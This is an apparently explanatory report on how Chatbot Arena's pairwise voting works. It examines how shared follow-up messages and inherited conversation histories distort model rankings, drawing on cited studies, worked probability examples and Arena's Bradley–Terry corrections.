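Comparing answers is also easier for voters, because they don't have to learn a common grading scale. Chiang and colleagues chose votes over scores for this reason, and there is experimental evidence to support their reasoning.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested the two kinds of judgement in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants. Some gave a number for every item, while others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher value. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure errors the same way for both groups.

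The people who compared made fewer errors in all seven experiments and finished sooner. When they judged distances between cities, they were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for those who gave numbers, and they took 84 seconds instead of 305. Some of the time saved came from giving one answer per pair instead of two. The advantage was much smaller for judging advertising taglines, the task closest to judging a chatbot's writing. Taglines have no correct answer, so Shah and colleagues measured how often participants disagreed, and found 29% disagreement for comparisons and 31% for scores.

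Research on search engines supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which people agreed with each other more when they chose the more relevant of two documents than when they graded each one.

Scores can also drift. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, note that the first model a person rates can influence their later ratings, and that the mix of people doing the rating can change over time. Researchers therefore often have to rate old models again alongside a new one. This would be a serious problem for Arena if it used scores, because it has been adding models since 2023 while users' expectations have risen. A vote compares two answers on the same day, so it doesn't require users to keep the same scoring standard over the years.

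But a vote holds less information than a pair of scores, because a narrow preference counts the same as an overwhelming one. Kirk and colleagues used a sliding scale partly for this reason, since researchers can turn scores into rankings but not rankings into scores. They accepted that the scale was more demanding for participants and that its scores were harder to compare between participants.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that scores can give better estimates than rankings alone, even when every judge uses the scale differently. That result is meant for careful work such as reviewing scientific papers, but Arena voting is much closer to a quick task done by a crowd. For such tasks, according to the same paper, rankings are often easier and faster to give, and people's scores may not even match their own rankings.

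Comparisons also don't always detect differences best. Smith and colleagues found that rating one chatbot at a time worked well when the chatbots were similar and differed only slightly in quality, for example because one was a larger version of the other. Comparisons did better when the chatbots differed more in kind, for example because they had different training data.

Sending both models the same message also lets Arena compare them without a fixed test set. Scores on an ordinary benchmark are comparable because every model answers the same questions. Arena's visitors keep bringing new questions, so if each visitor talked to only one model, different models would be judged on different questions. The shared message ensures that the two models in a battle are judged on the same one. Nobody has to write the questions in advance, rate their difficulty or keep them secret. Even a strange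 or badly worded question is usable, because both models receive it.

Sending both models the same message makes them comparable only within that battle. Messages differ between battles, so some pairs of models will get harder questions than others. Arena relies on pairing models at random and collecting many votes to even this out.

Finally, voting takes little effort. The visitor already has a question, reads two answers and clicks once. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study filled in a survey, held several conversations and rated many aspects of each. They took 70 minutes on average and were paid £9 an hour. The study collected about 8,000 conversations, which contain far more detail than Arena's votes, but few people would do that much work without pay.

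### What stays the same on the first turn

When a new chat begins with a battle, both models receive the same message with no chat history. The same person then judges both answers at the same time. Any difference between the answers must therefore come from the models, the way their operators run them, or chance.

Operators can also choose settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. FastChat, the software behind the original site, passed the same basic settings to both models but also called for each model's recommended configuration. This seems reasonable, since people normally use a model with its recommended settings. A vote therefore compares two products as their developers intend people to use them, and the underlying networks may not have run under identical conditions.

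The models can also differ in speed. Voters see each reply as it is generated, and they may rate a model lower because its reply is slow. FastChat updated the display less often for Google's Gemini models, because their text arrived in larger pieces and would otherwise have appeared too fast.

Chance still affects each vote, because the vote compares a single reply from each model, and a model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Wang found that when both models get the same questions, this randomness typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing reduced that to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem reduced it further, to between 2 and 4. Arena can't ask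 a visitor to read twenty answers from the same model, so it has to average over many votes from different people.

With those qualifications, the first turn is a fair comparison for that person and that prompt, but other people with other prompts may prefer a different model. Kirk and colleagues also sent each opening message to several models at once, up to four, and had one person judge all the replies. When they applied the same ranking method to their own data and to Arena's, GPT models did significantly worse in their data and open models such as Zephyr 7B did significantly better. They suggest that their more controversial topics, more varied participants or different incentives may explain this. They had also told the models to keep replies to 50 words, which limited any advantage from writing longer replies. Two rankings based on fair comparisons can still disagree, because each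 averages over a different mix of people and prompts.

The two models' first replies may differ only in wording, or one model may answer the question while the other asks for more details. If the person writes again before voting, both models still receive the same message, but their conversation histories now differ.

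## What changes when the two models must share every later message?

Sending the same first message to both models is a sound control, because the person writes it before either model has replied. From the second turn on, the person writes after reading both models' replies, so those replies partly shape each new message. Sending the same message to both models can then remove some of the difference between them that the vote ought to measure.

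A chatbot's replies affect what its user says next. If the chatbot asks for a missing detail, offers a choice or points out a problem, the user's next message may be much more useful. This influence, or steering, is part of what makes a model good or bad at long conversations.

Google's LearnLM Team, which develops AI for teaching, pointed out in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) that good tutors guide a student through a long exchange and adapt as they go. Chatbot Arena and similar tools send both models identical inputs on every turn, so they offer "no way to see how each model would independently shepherd the student". The same reasoning applies to any conversation in which the replies affect what the person writes next.

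### One message that depends on two histories

In a direct chat with model A, the person's next message depends on one history, $h^A_t$. If $p$ gives the probability of each message the person might write, then

$$u_t \sim p(u \mid h^A_t).$$

With model B alone, the message would come from $p(u \mid h^B_t)$. In a battle the person has read both columns and writes one message for both, so it comes from a different distribution:

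$$u_t \sim q(u \mid h^A_t, h^B_t).$$

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, uses a similar formula to separate interactive tests from static ones. In an interactive test, the next input depends on the model's reply, while in a static test the researchers choose the inputs beforehand. A battle with several turns fits neither description well, because each later message responds to two models at once.

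The difference affects the whole conversation. Let $\pi_A$ be the probability that model A gives a particular reply to what it receives. The probability of a whole conversation with A alone is

$$\prod_{t} p(u_t \mid h^A_t)\,\pi_A(a_t \mid h^A_t, u_t).$$

In a battle, the probability of the two conversations together is

$$\prod_{t} q(u_t \mid h^A_t, h^B_t)\,\pi_A(a_t \mid h^A_t, u_t)\,\pi_B(b_t \mid h^B_t, u_t).$$

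The term for model A is the same in both formulas because A responds the same way to what it receives. Only the person's term has changed, and B's replies affect A's conversation through that term.

After several turns, the vote therefore compares two conversations that the models would probably not have had alone. Smith and colleagues distinguish comparing two chatbots' responses at every turn from comparing two entire conversations, each with a different chatbot. In a long battle, the voter can read both conversations from start to finish, as in the second method, but the user's messages are the same in each.

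Sharing later messages also causes a problem for the Bradley–Terry ranking formula, which gives each model a single strength regardless of its opponent. If model B's replies change the messages that model A receives, how well A does can depend on which model it is paired with.

### When one model asks and the other answers

Suppose someone pastes in a list of appointments with dates such as 03/04/2027 and asks for a schedule. Model A asks whether the day or the month comes first. Model B assumes that the month comes first and produces a complete schedule. The person has one text box and can respond in several ways:

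- **Answer A's question.** The person writes "The day comes first." Model A now has what it needs. So does model B, which never asked, and it can correct its schedule.
- **Respond to B's schedule.** The person writes "Thanks, now add travel times." That suits B, but A has no schedule to add them to and still doesn't know how to read the dates. It must guess or ask again.
- **Write something vague.** "Please carry on" makes some sense in both columns, but it doesn't tell either model how to read the dates.
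- **Vote now.** One column contains a finished schedule and the other contains a question.

The person could also address the models separately in one message, for example by telling "the one that asked" that the day comes first. Both models would still receive the whole message, including the answer to A's question.

If model A asks a direct question, many people will probably answer it. Both models receive the answer, so A steers both conversations and B gets the information without asking for it. Similarly, if two doctors examined a patient in the same room and one asked about allergies, both would hear the answer and prescribe safely. An observer who saw only the prescriptions would think the two doctors equally careful.

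Steering can also harm the other model. If model A ends its reply by offering to turn the schedule into a table, the person may write "Yes, please." Model B made no offer, so it has to work out what the person accepted.

If the person votes at once, B probably wins. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that people who judge a single turn struggle to assess what a clarifying question is worth. They speculate that people therefore prefer "complete but presumptuous answers", and that chatbots often guess partly because they are trained on such preferences. This explanation fits the choice that an Arena voter faces. Arena also draws a new pair of models after each vote, so if the person later explains the date format, the explanation will normally go to other models.

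### How much of a difference can disappear?

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. It needs five assumptions:

- The two readings of the dates are equally likely, so B guesses correctly half the time.
- Model A always asks, and the person always gives a clear answer when talking to A alone.
- Either model succeeds 90% of the time with the right reading and never with the wrong one.
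- The person doesn't notice a wrong reading during the conversation, but the final judgement correctly reflects whether the schedule is right.
- Once both models' chances of success are set, one model's success doesn't make the other's more or less likely.

In separate conversations, A succeeds 90% of the time and B succeeds $0.5 \times 0.9 = 45\%$ of the time. Only A succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.55 = 49.5\%$ of pairs, and only B succeeds in $0.45 \times 0.1 = 4.5\%$. If both models receive the answer to A's question, each succeeds 90% of the time.

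| Outcome | Separate conversations | Both receive the answer to A's question |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 49.5% | 9% |
| Only B succeeds | 4.5% | 9% |
| Both succeed | 40.5% | 81% |
| Neither succeeds | 5.5% | 1% |

If people vote for the only model that succeeded, A wins 11 decisive votes for every one that B wins in separate conversations. On Arena's scale that is a gap of

$$400 \log_{10} 11 \approx 417 \text{ points}.$$

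With the shared answer, the decisive votes split equally, so the gap is zero. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, would reduce the gap measured in separate conversations to about 168 points and leave the gap with the shared answer at zero.

The person's other possible replies don't reveal A's advantage either. If the person responds only to B's schedule or writes something vague, and A then guesses, both models succeed 45% of the time. If the person votes immediately, A has produced no schedule. Under these assumptions, A's approach never gives it a lead in the battle, although it doubles the success rate in ordinary use.

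The shared message can even reverse the order of two models. Suppose model C also asks about the dates, but succeeds only 80% of the time once it knows the answer. In separate conversations, C succeeds 80% of the time and B 45%, which gives C a lead of about 276 points from decisive votes. In a battle where the person answers C's question, B sees the answer too, so B succeeds 90% of the time to C's 80% and leads by about 141 points. B is better at writing schedules, and its failure to find out what the person wanted no longer affects the result.

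The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. If one reading is right 80% of the time and B always chooses it, B succeeds in 72% of separate conversations and the gap there falls from 417 points to about 218. If the readings are equally likely but the person notices and corrects half of B's wrong guesses, B succeeds in 67.5% of them and the gap is about 255 points. With a shared answer, the gap is still zero in both cases.

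The score gap depends on whether the two models' successes are independent, but the difference in their success rates does not. Suppose A succeeds on 90% of requests and B on 45%, and B succeeds only where A also does. Then A alone succeeds in 45% of pairs and B alone in none, so the score gap estimated from decisive votes has no upper limit.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet. If a voter never discovers that a schedule is wrong, separate conversations won't reveal the difference either. An Arena user could check a date against a calendar, but might not learn for months that a tax calculation was based on a misread question.

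Requests with several readings are common, at least among search queries. Zhang and colleagues used a collection of questions typed into Google, and other researchers' annotators had judged about 56% of them ambiguous. The ambiguous questions in the test set had an average of 3.7 answers. The proportion may be lower for messages to chatbots, because search queries tend to be short. Asking about every small ambiguity would also soon annoy people, so the calculation applies only where a clarifying question is worth the extra turn.

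### What happens with borrowed messages

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence. It tested models with a simulated user, played by a language model, that reacts to each reply but follows a hidden plan for which facts to reveal and when. In one scenario, a beginner's inventory spreadsheet grows, request by request, into a large business system with barcode scanning and links to several shops. The simulated user then asks for a timetable to build it all within a couple of months. To pass, a model must recognise how large the project has become and reject that timetable.

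Chen and colleagues tested whether the user messages from one model's conversation could be reused with another model. They took cases in which one model had passed and another had failed, then reran the failing model with the user messages from the passing model's conversation. It passed in 45.8% of cases. When they reran the passing model with the user messages from the failing model's conversation, it failed in 54.2% of cases.

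These models started with opposite verdicts, and each verdict could only be pass or fail, so any change in the second model's verdict made it match the first's, even if the change was due to chance. To estimate how often verdicts change by chance, Chen and colleagues gave models the user messages from their own earlier runs, and only 3.6% of verdicts changed. Most of the effect must therefore have come from using another model's conversation.

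The improvement is particularly relevant to Arena. Some models may have started to fail because the borrowed messages didn't fit their own replies, but a poor fit is a less likely reason for failing models to pass. The messages more likely contained something useful that the passing model's replies had prompted, or at least left out something that had misled the failing model.

These percentages are not a reliable estimate of the effect on Arena votes, because Chen and colleagues chose pairs with different verdicts and used deliberately difficult scenarios and simulated users. Each borrowed message was also written in reply to only one model, whereas an Arena user reads both models' replies. The experiment does show that user messages depend on which model they answer, and that this can change which model succeeds.

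### Tutors and agents

A tutor's choice of exercise depends on what the student has just done. Suppose a student asks two models for help with fractions. Model A sets a short exercise, $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}$, to find out what the student already knows. Model B explains the whole method and then sets a harder problem.

The student tries A's exercise and writes "I got 2/5." The wrong answer shows that the student added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. Model A can explain that mistake, but model B receives an answer to a problem it never set. If the student writes out the whole sum, B can make the same diagnosis, even though A's exercise produced the evidence.

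The student has also read B's explanation, which may help them get A's exercise right. Model A might then move on too quickly because the student seems to understand fractions. A separate text box for each model wouldn't solve this, because the same person would still be learning from both.

Agents have a similar problem, and it grows as they work. Suppose someone asks two agents to make a website load faster. Agent A proposes a plan and waits for approval, while Agent B immediately shrinks the images and changes the database. The person approves A's plan but adds, "Leave the database alone." This limits work that A hasn't started, but B has already changed the database, so for B the message is a complaint, and obeying it may mean undoing an hour's work.

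After a few more turns, the agents may have different files, errors and unfinished tasks. An instruction to "shorten the second section" may refer to a section that only one agent has written. Li, Shen and colleagues mention a related case in programming, where a suggested bug fix can produce new error messages that determine what the model sees next.

Such corrections are a normal part of working with agents. Arena found that people usually hand over a whole job in their first message but take back some control after seeing the first response. One correction it lists is "you misread the file". If a person sent that message to two agents and only one had misread the file, the other might change work that was already right. Arena doesn't use pairwise votes to rank agents, though it doesn't cite the shared message as the reason.

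### When the shared message does no harm

Sharing a message does no harm if the person would have written the same thing to either model alone. In the notation above, the condition is

$$q(u \mid h^A_t, h^B_t) = p(u \mid h^A_t) = p(u \mid h^B_t).$$

Sharing later messages can't cause a problem in a battle that ends after one turn. Early Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so for most of those votes the shared message was a good control. Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, suggested that LMSYS change the interface to encourage longer conversations. That would have given voters more to judge, but more votes would also have depended on shared follow-ups.

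The condition also holds when someone has written the follow-ups beforehand. MT-Bench, for example, has 80 two-turn conversations, and every model receives the same second question regardless of its first reply. Such a test can't measure how a model steers a conversation, but it does prevent either model from steering the other's.

A fixed script of user messages works only if the later messages still make sense after each model's replies. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation models, gives every model the same complete history, including the assistant's earlier replies, and judges only its response to the last message. It avoids playing recorded user messages one after another because if a model's first reply differs even slightly from the one in the original recording, the next message and its marking scheme may become "semantically invalid".

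That makes the final question identical for every model, but the result can depend on who wrote the history. Chen and colleagues also tested this on the same kind of pairs, where one model had passed and the other had failed. When a failing model received a passing model's whole conversation and wrote only the last reply, it passed in 62.5% of cases. When a passing model received a failing model's conversation, it failed in 60.4% of cases. No verdicts changed when models received their own conversations.

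The shared message is also less of a problem when the two replies are similar. In the sourdough example, both explanations were hard to follow, so a request for a simpler version suited both models equally well. The wording can differ as long as both replies give the person the same reason to write the next message. This may often happen when today's leading models answer straightforward questions. It is less likely when one model asks for details and the other makes an assumption, and steering matters most in those conversations.

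Some follow-ups have little to do with the replies. A person might plan from the start to ask for a summary and then a French translation, or might change the subject. Lambert gives an example from Arena's data in which someone asked whether it was right to aim for a certain percentage of women in management and, after the model replied, asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But they also told the model to "relax" and give a fun answer, which sounds like a reaction to a stiff first reply.

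*MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on routers, programs that choose which model should answer each message, gives some idea of how often later messages depend on earlier turns. It uses WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, 41% of which have more than one turn. In a sample of these multi-turn conversations, removing the earlier turns lowered the response's quality score by at least three points on a ten-point scale for 58.7% of messages. This is only a rough guide to the problem on Arena, because a message can make sense on its own and still be a reaction to a reply. For example, someone may write "Explain photosynthesis to a child" only because the first explanation was too difficult.

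Each model sometimes benefits from its opponent's questions, so the remaining effects would cancel out over many battles if all models asked equally good questions equally often. But a model that asks more questions than its opponents helps them more than they help it, and random pairing only spreads that benefit across all of them. More votes would make the ranking more precise but would not remove this bias.

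### Is an unexpected follow-up worth testing?

A defender of the shared message could argue that real conversations also contain awkward follow-ups, because people change their minds, misread replies and refer to things the model has never seen. In the appointments example, B has already put the month first when it is told that the day comes first. A good model will rebuild the whole schedule, while a poor one may apologise and change a single date, and that difference would matter to users.

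Models vary widely in how they handle changes of direction. In one group of scenarios in *TurnFlow*, the simulated user moves on to practical details while a larger decision is still unresolved, and the model needs to return to that decision. The nine models passed between 10.5% and 54.4% of these scenarios. Their results on keeping track of several stated requirements were much closer, between 87% and 96%.

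Battles test recovery from a wrong assumption unevenly. The user's message about the dates answers a question in model A's reply, while model B has to correct an assumption it已 made. In another battle, the roles may be reversed, or both replies may have included the question. The difficulty of the follow-up therefore depends on the opponent, and the vote doesn't show whether recovery decided the result. To test recovery fairly, researchers could give every model the same kind of mistake to correct and then send the same correction.

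Fixed user messages also let researchers study how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) took recorded conversations, replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final response again. They left the user's messages unchanged. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. If users had reacted to the edited replies, the researchers couldn't have told whether the improvement came from the model's history or from different user messages. They state that their estimates exclude any later adaptation by the user.

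When both models in a battle receive the same user messages, a vote can show which model's conversation the person prefers given those messages, but not which model would have led the person to the better conversation.

However, letting each conversation develop separately sacrifices some of the precision of a paired comparison, so researchers may need more conversations to detect a small difference. *LearnLM* (2024), an earlier study by the same Google team, warned that people's unscripted conversations with AI often wander, which makes them hard to compare. For example, one person may spend ten turns on fractions with A and then ask B about decimals.

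That may be acceptable when the difference in steering is large. Under the assumptions of the appointments example, twenty pairs of separate conversations would produce on average about ten wins for A and one for B. If everyone answered A's question, the two models would look equally good even after a million battles.

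## What do votes cast in mid-conversation show?

Few Arena votes concern conversations long enough for steering to matter much. Early battles averaged 1.3 turns, according to Chiang and colleagues. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which introduced a public collection of about 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, reports that 17.76% of conversations had more than one turn after the rebuilt site launched on 27 May.

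The newest figure comes from compar:IA, the French government's site. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes that named a winner and found that only 11.3% came after more than one user message. In about 11.2% of conversations, some of which may also be in the first group, people kept talking after they voted. Counting the turns in finished conversations would therefore overstate how much voters had seen before voting.

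A person can vote several times in one chat. LMArena calls a vote's position in the session its evaluation order. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, which means sessions averaged about 1.4 votes, although one had 118. The 17.76% figure covers only first votes, so that no session counts more than once. If the 70% and 17.76% figures describe the same set of votes, about 58% of all votes compared two replies to a single opening message, 12% were first votes after a longer exchange, and 30% were later votes.

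When a user first votes after several turns, each model has written all the earlier replies in its own conversation. By a later vote, other models have usually written at least some of those replies.

### Why people keep going

Voters decide how long a battle lasts, and on the original site they could keep chatting if the first replies left them undecided. Longer battles should therefore include a disproportionate share of close contests.

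This can shrink the measured gap between two models even if neither gets better or worse as the conversation goes on. Suppose half the battles between a stronger and a weaker model are clear and half are close. The stronger model wins 80% of the clear ones and 55% of the close ones. People vote after the first replies in 90% of clear battles but in only half of close ones.

| | Votes after one turn | Votes after several turns |
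|---|---|---|
| Share that are close contests | 36% | 83% |
| Stronger model's win rate | 71% | 59% |
| Gap in Arena points | about 156 | about 64 |

The weaker model does not catch up in long conversations, though someone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that it does. The only difference is which battles lasted.

Besides indecision, Zilinskas and colleagues mention the prompt, the person's goals and the quality of the earlier answers as reasons to continue a conversation. They found that each standard deviation of difference in bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning for the model that used more of it in single-turn battles, but only 7.4% higher odds in longer ones. People may see through formatting once they have talked to a model for a while, or voters who are easily swayed by formatting may vote sooner. Zilinskas and colleagues present the difference as a description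 of two groups, not as an effect of longer conversations.

Researchers can avoid these complications by discarding the votes that cause them. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses only first votes that picked a winner in single-turn battles within a length limit. That left 65,636 of the 135,634 battles in the 2025 collection. The comparison is cleaner, but it provides no evidence about later turns.

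### What the next pair inherits

In the May 2025 interface, a person could continue the conversation after voting, but with two new models. Suppose models A and B have answered the message $u_1$ with $a_1$ and $b_1$. The person votes, sees the models' names and writes a follow-up, $u_2$. The site then draws model C for the left column and model D for the right.

| The person's vote | What C receives | What D receives |
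|---|---|---|
| A is better | $u_1,\ a_1,\ u_2$ | $u_1,\ a_1,\ u_2$ |
| B is better | $u_1,\ b_1,\ u_2$ | $u_1,\ b_1,\ u_2$ |
| Tie, or both are bad | $u_1,\ a_1,\ u_2$ | $u_1,\ b_1,\ u_2$ |

LMArena gave both models the winning reply for fairness. After a decisive vote, the two inputs are identical again, as on the first turn. The person's follow-up suits both conversations equally because both contain the reply that person preferred. This solves much of the problem with shared messages, but it requires both models to continue a conversation in which neither has taken part.

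After a tie, C and D receive different histories, and neither model wrote the replies in its own history. If $a_1$ contains a question and $b_1$ contains an assumption, C continues from the question and D from the assumption.

These rules describe the 2025 votes. As noted earlier, Arena's current guidance is less clear about what a new pair inherits.

### Which models gained and lost

LMArena compared scores from first votes alone with scores from all votes, applying style control to both. Including later votes lowered every Gemini model's score. It also noticeably lowered the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, while raising those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the comparison still shows that a model's standing can depend on when in a session people vote.

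To find out why, LMArena looked separately at later votes in which the last reply in the history came from another Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline between first and second votes was much smaller in these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was smaller still. This suggests the Gemini models did worse partly because they had to continue from other companies' replies.

The same test gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. Both o3 and o4-mini declined on later votes, while ChatGPT-4o barely changed. Restricting the history to GPT models sometimes raised win rates and sometimes lowered them, so the Gemini models' gains did not come from a general benefit of continuing from a related model's reply.

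The Gemini result may also reflect voters' existing preferences, since someone who has just chosen a Gemini reply has shown a liking for Gemini's answers. Suppose there are two equally large groups of voters, and Gemini wins 70% of the time with one and 50% with the other, for an overall win rate of 60%. Among people who have just chosen a Gemini reply, 58% belong to the first group, so Gemini should win about 62% of their next votes even if the history has no effect. If the two groups' rates were 90% and 30%, Gemini should win 75% of those votes.

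Ties could help separate voters' tastes from the effect of the conversation history. After a tie between a Gemini model and a competitor, a newly drawn Gemini model could continue from either reply, depending on which side of the screen it appears on. If the site assigns sides at random, voters' tastes should on average be the same in both cases, and any difference in win rate would come from the earlier reply. Far fewer votes would qualify, but the public collection has the data needed to find them.

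People may also judge more harshly after seeing an excellent reply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions had not changed. People did become harder to please over time, with the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rising by 1.71 percentage points a month. But having just seen stronger models did not make a voter's next vote harsher.

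Those votes came from the old site, where each new battle started a new conversation, so the result may not fully apply to a continuing chat. In any case, harsher judgement would affect both models, so it is unlikely to explain why one company's models lose ground to another's.

The people voting and the topics they ask about also change with evaluation order. Someone who casts a fifth vote in one chat may be debugging a program, while someone who leaves after one vote may have asked for a joke. LMArena took Claude 3.7 Sonnet's higher win rate on later votes as a sign of "strong performance in longer conversations". The model may have been good at continuing what others had started, or at the kinds of task that people continue.

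### Changing models in a controlled test

An experiment without voters gives better evidence that inherited history matters. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last one. They then compared the result with the second model's score when it had written the whole conversation itself. In symbols, the effect of a change from model A to model B in one conversation is

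$$S(A, B) - S(B, B).$$

In each score $S$, the first letter stands for the model that wrote the earlier replies and the second for the model that wrote the last one. Each difference compares two versions of the same test conversation, so both conditions contain the same kinds of people and tasks. This isn't guaranteed for Arena's later votes.

They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions in a row about a passage. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and a program checks whether the model has met them all. Switching models had a statistically significant effect for 16 pairs on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each test.

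On Multi-IF the effects ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. Some examples show how much the direction of the change matters:

| Earlier replies | Last reply | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 nano | +13.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 nano | +9.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 nano | +10.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 | −4.5 |

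The last of these effects just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The large gains for GPT-5 nano, the weakest of OpenAI's three models in the test, suggest that a weak model can benefit from good earlier replies. It can copy their format or continue an approach that already meets the requirements. Khraishi and colleagues note that the score partly reflects how well the first model handled the early turns, so part of the gain may also come directly from those replies.

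CoQA shows that the conversation history can mislead a model even when the right information is available. The passage stays in the conversation, so the second model can always check it. Yet DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale when it took over from GPT-5 nano. Khraishi and colleagues think a model sometimes stays consistent with the earlier answers instead of going back to the passage.

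Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 4.5 and 8.6 points higher on Multi-IF after replies from each of the other eight models than after its own. On Arena, it had done worse with mixed histories. Both findings can be true, because checking requirements with a program measures something different from asking people to compare answers. But the Multi-IF result means that Gemini models aren't simply bad at continuing other models' conversations.

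### Battles in the middle of a direct chat

Battles in Direct, the direct-chat experiment mentioned earlier, produces another kind of mid-conversation vote. From March 2026, Arena turned 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. It began counting these votes in its rankings on 12 May and gradually added those collected since March over the following month.

Arena decides which sessions to convert, so a battle doesn't reach a later turn merely because the voter found the first replies too close to call, as can happen in ordinary battles. The conversations are also useful because they have longer and harder prompts and more coding than ordinary battles.

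But people can skip a direct battle, and Arena discards the skips, so it keeps only votes for a winner. If people tend to skip when they can't choose, these votes will include too few close contests, whereas ordinary multi-turn battles probably include too many.

Arena found two biases in the new votes. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the earlier turns. It added a term for each to the Bradley–Terry formula on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Leaving out the style terms, the formula becomes roughly

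$$\ln \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = b_A - b_B + \lambda d + \kappa\,(s_A - s_B).$$

Here A is the model on the left, and $d$ is 1 in a direct battle and 0 otherwise. The term $s_A$ is 1 if the battle is direct and model A comes from the same company as the earlier turns, and 0 otherwise. The term $s_B$ works the same way for model B. If both models or neither come from that company, the last term is zero. The program estimates $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ along with the models' strengths.

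Arena didn't say in its announcement how large either advantage was or why voters favour the same company. A model may continue a conversation better when the earlier replies resemble its own. The voter may notice a change of tone and prefer the reply that fits the conversation so far. Or the voter may like that company's models in general, which would explain why they chose one for the direct chat.

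The correction makes sense in all three cases if the aim is to rank models for people in general. Without it, a company whose models are popular in direct chat would more often benefit from its own models' chat histories and its own supporters. The announcement presents the new terms as corrections for direct-chat votes and doesn't mention votes cast later in ordinary battles, where LMArena had found a similar pattern for Gemini a year earlier.

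### What one average correction can remove

The company term has one coefficient, $\kappa$, for all companies. It can therefore remove an advantage that is the same size for every company but that some receive more often, though not differences in the advantage's size between companies.

The table shows the effect on the average scores of two companies, X and Y, in two invented cases where their models are equally good. It approximates the averages by weighting small advantages by how often they occur, and it ignores the histories that favour the companies' opponents. In both cases the program estimates an average advantage of 40 points.

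| | Battles with own company's history | Advantage in those battles | Effect on score before correction | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, company X | 30% | 40 points | +12 | 0 |
| Case 1, company Y | 10% | 40 points | +4 | 0 |
| Case 2, company X | 20% | 60 points | +12 | +4 |
| Case 2, company Y | 20% | 20 points | +4 | −4 |

Before correction, X has an undeserved lead of 8 points in both cases. In the first case, the correction removes the lead. In the second, it lowers both scores equally, so X still leads by 8 points, which is more than the 7 points that separated the top two models in late November 2026.

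The experimental results suggest that the second case is realistic. On Multi-IF, when one OpenAI model took over from another, the later model's success rate changed by −4.5 to +10.6 points, depending on the pair. Arena's term would treat all of those histories alike. It would also treat all histories from other companies alike, although Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 7.6 points after GPT-5 nano and gained 1.5 after Gemini 3 Flash.

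Khraishi and colleagues tried a more detailed summary, with one number for how much each model's replies help or harm its successors and another for how well it copes with other models' replies:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \epsilon_{A,B}.$$

In this formula, $\Delta_{A \to B}$ is the average effect of a change from A to B, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_A$ describes the earlier model and $\beta_B$ the later one. The formula accounted for 70% of the variation between pairs on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The rest, $\epsilon_{A,B}$, depended on the particular pair of models or on chance. Two numbers per model thus leave out more than a quarter of the variation, and Arena's correction uses only one number for all models together.

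Arena could estimate a separate advantage for each company, or for histories of different lengths. Each extra term would need enough votes, and a new model has few. A single average advantage is a reasonable start, but the adjusted scores can still depend on who wrote the history.

### The current model against a newcomer

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also collects votes by interrupting ordinary conversations, but uses a different comparison. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat application in which registered users can choose and switch models. The application occasionally offers users a blind comparison between their current model, which Scale AI calls the "in-flow" model, and another model. Both replies appear together, and the user can prefer either one or choose "both good" or "both bad".

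The winning reply becomes part of the conversation, or the current model's reply if the vote is a tie. The application encourages the user to switch to the winning model but doesn't require it.

| | Later votes on Arena, 2025 | Battles in Direct | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compete | Two new models | Two randomly drawn models | The current model and a newcomer |
| Who wrote the history | Usually models from earlier battles | Usually the person's chosen model | Often the current model |
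| What starts the comparison | The person carries on after a vote | Arena converts the session | The application offers a comparison |
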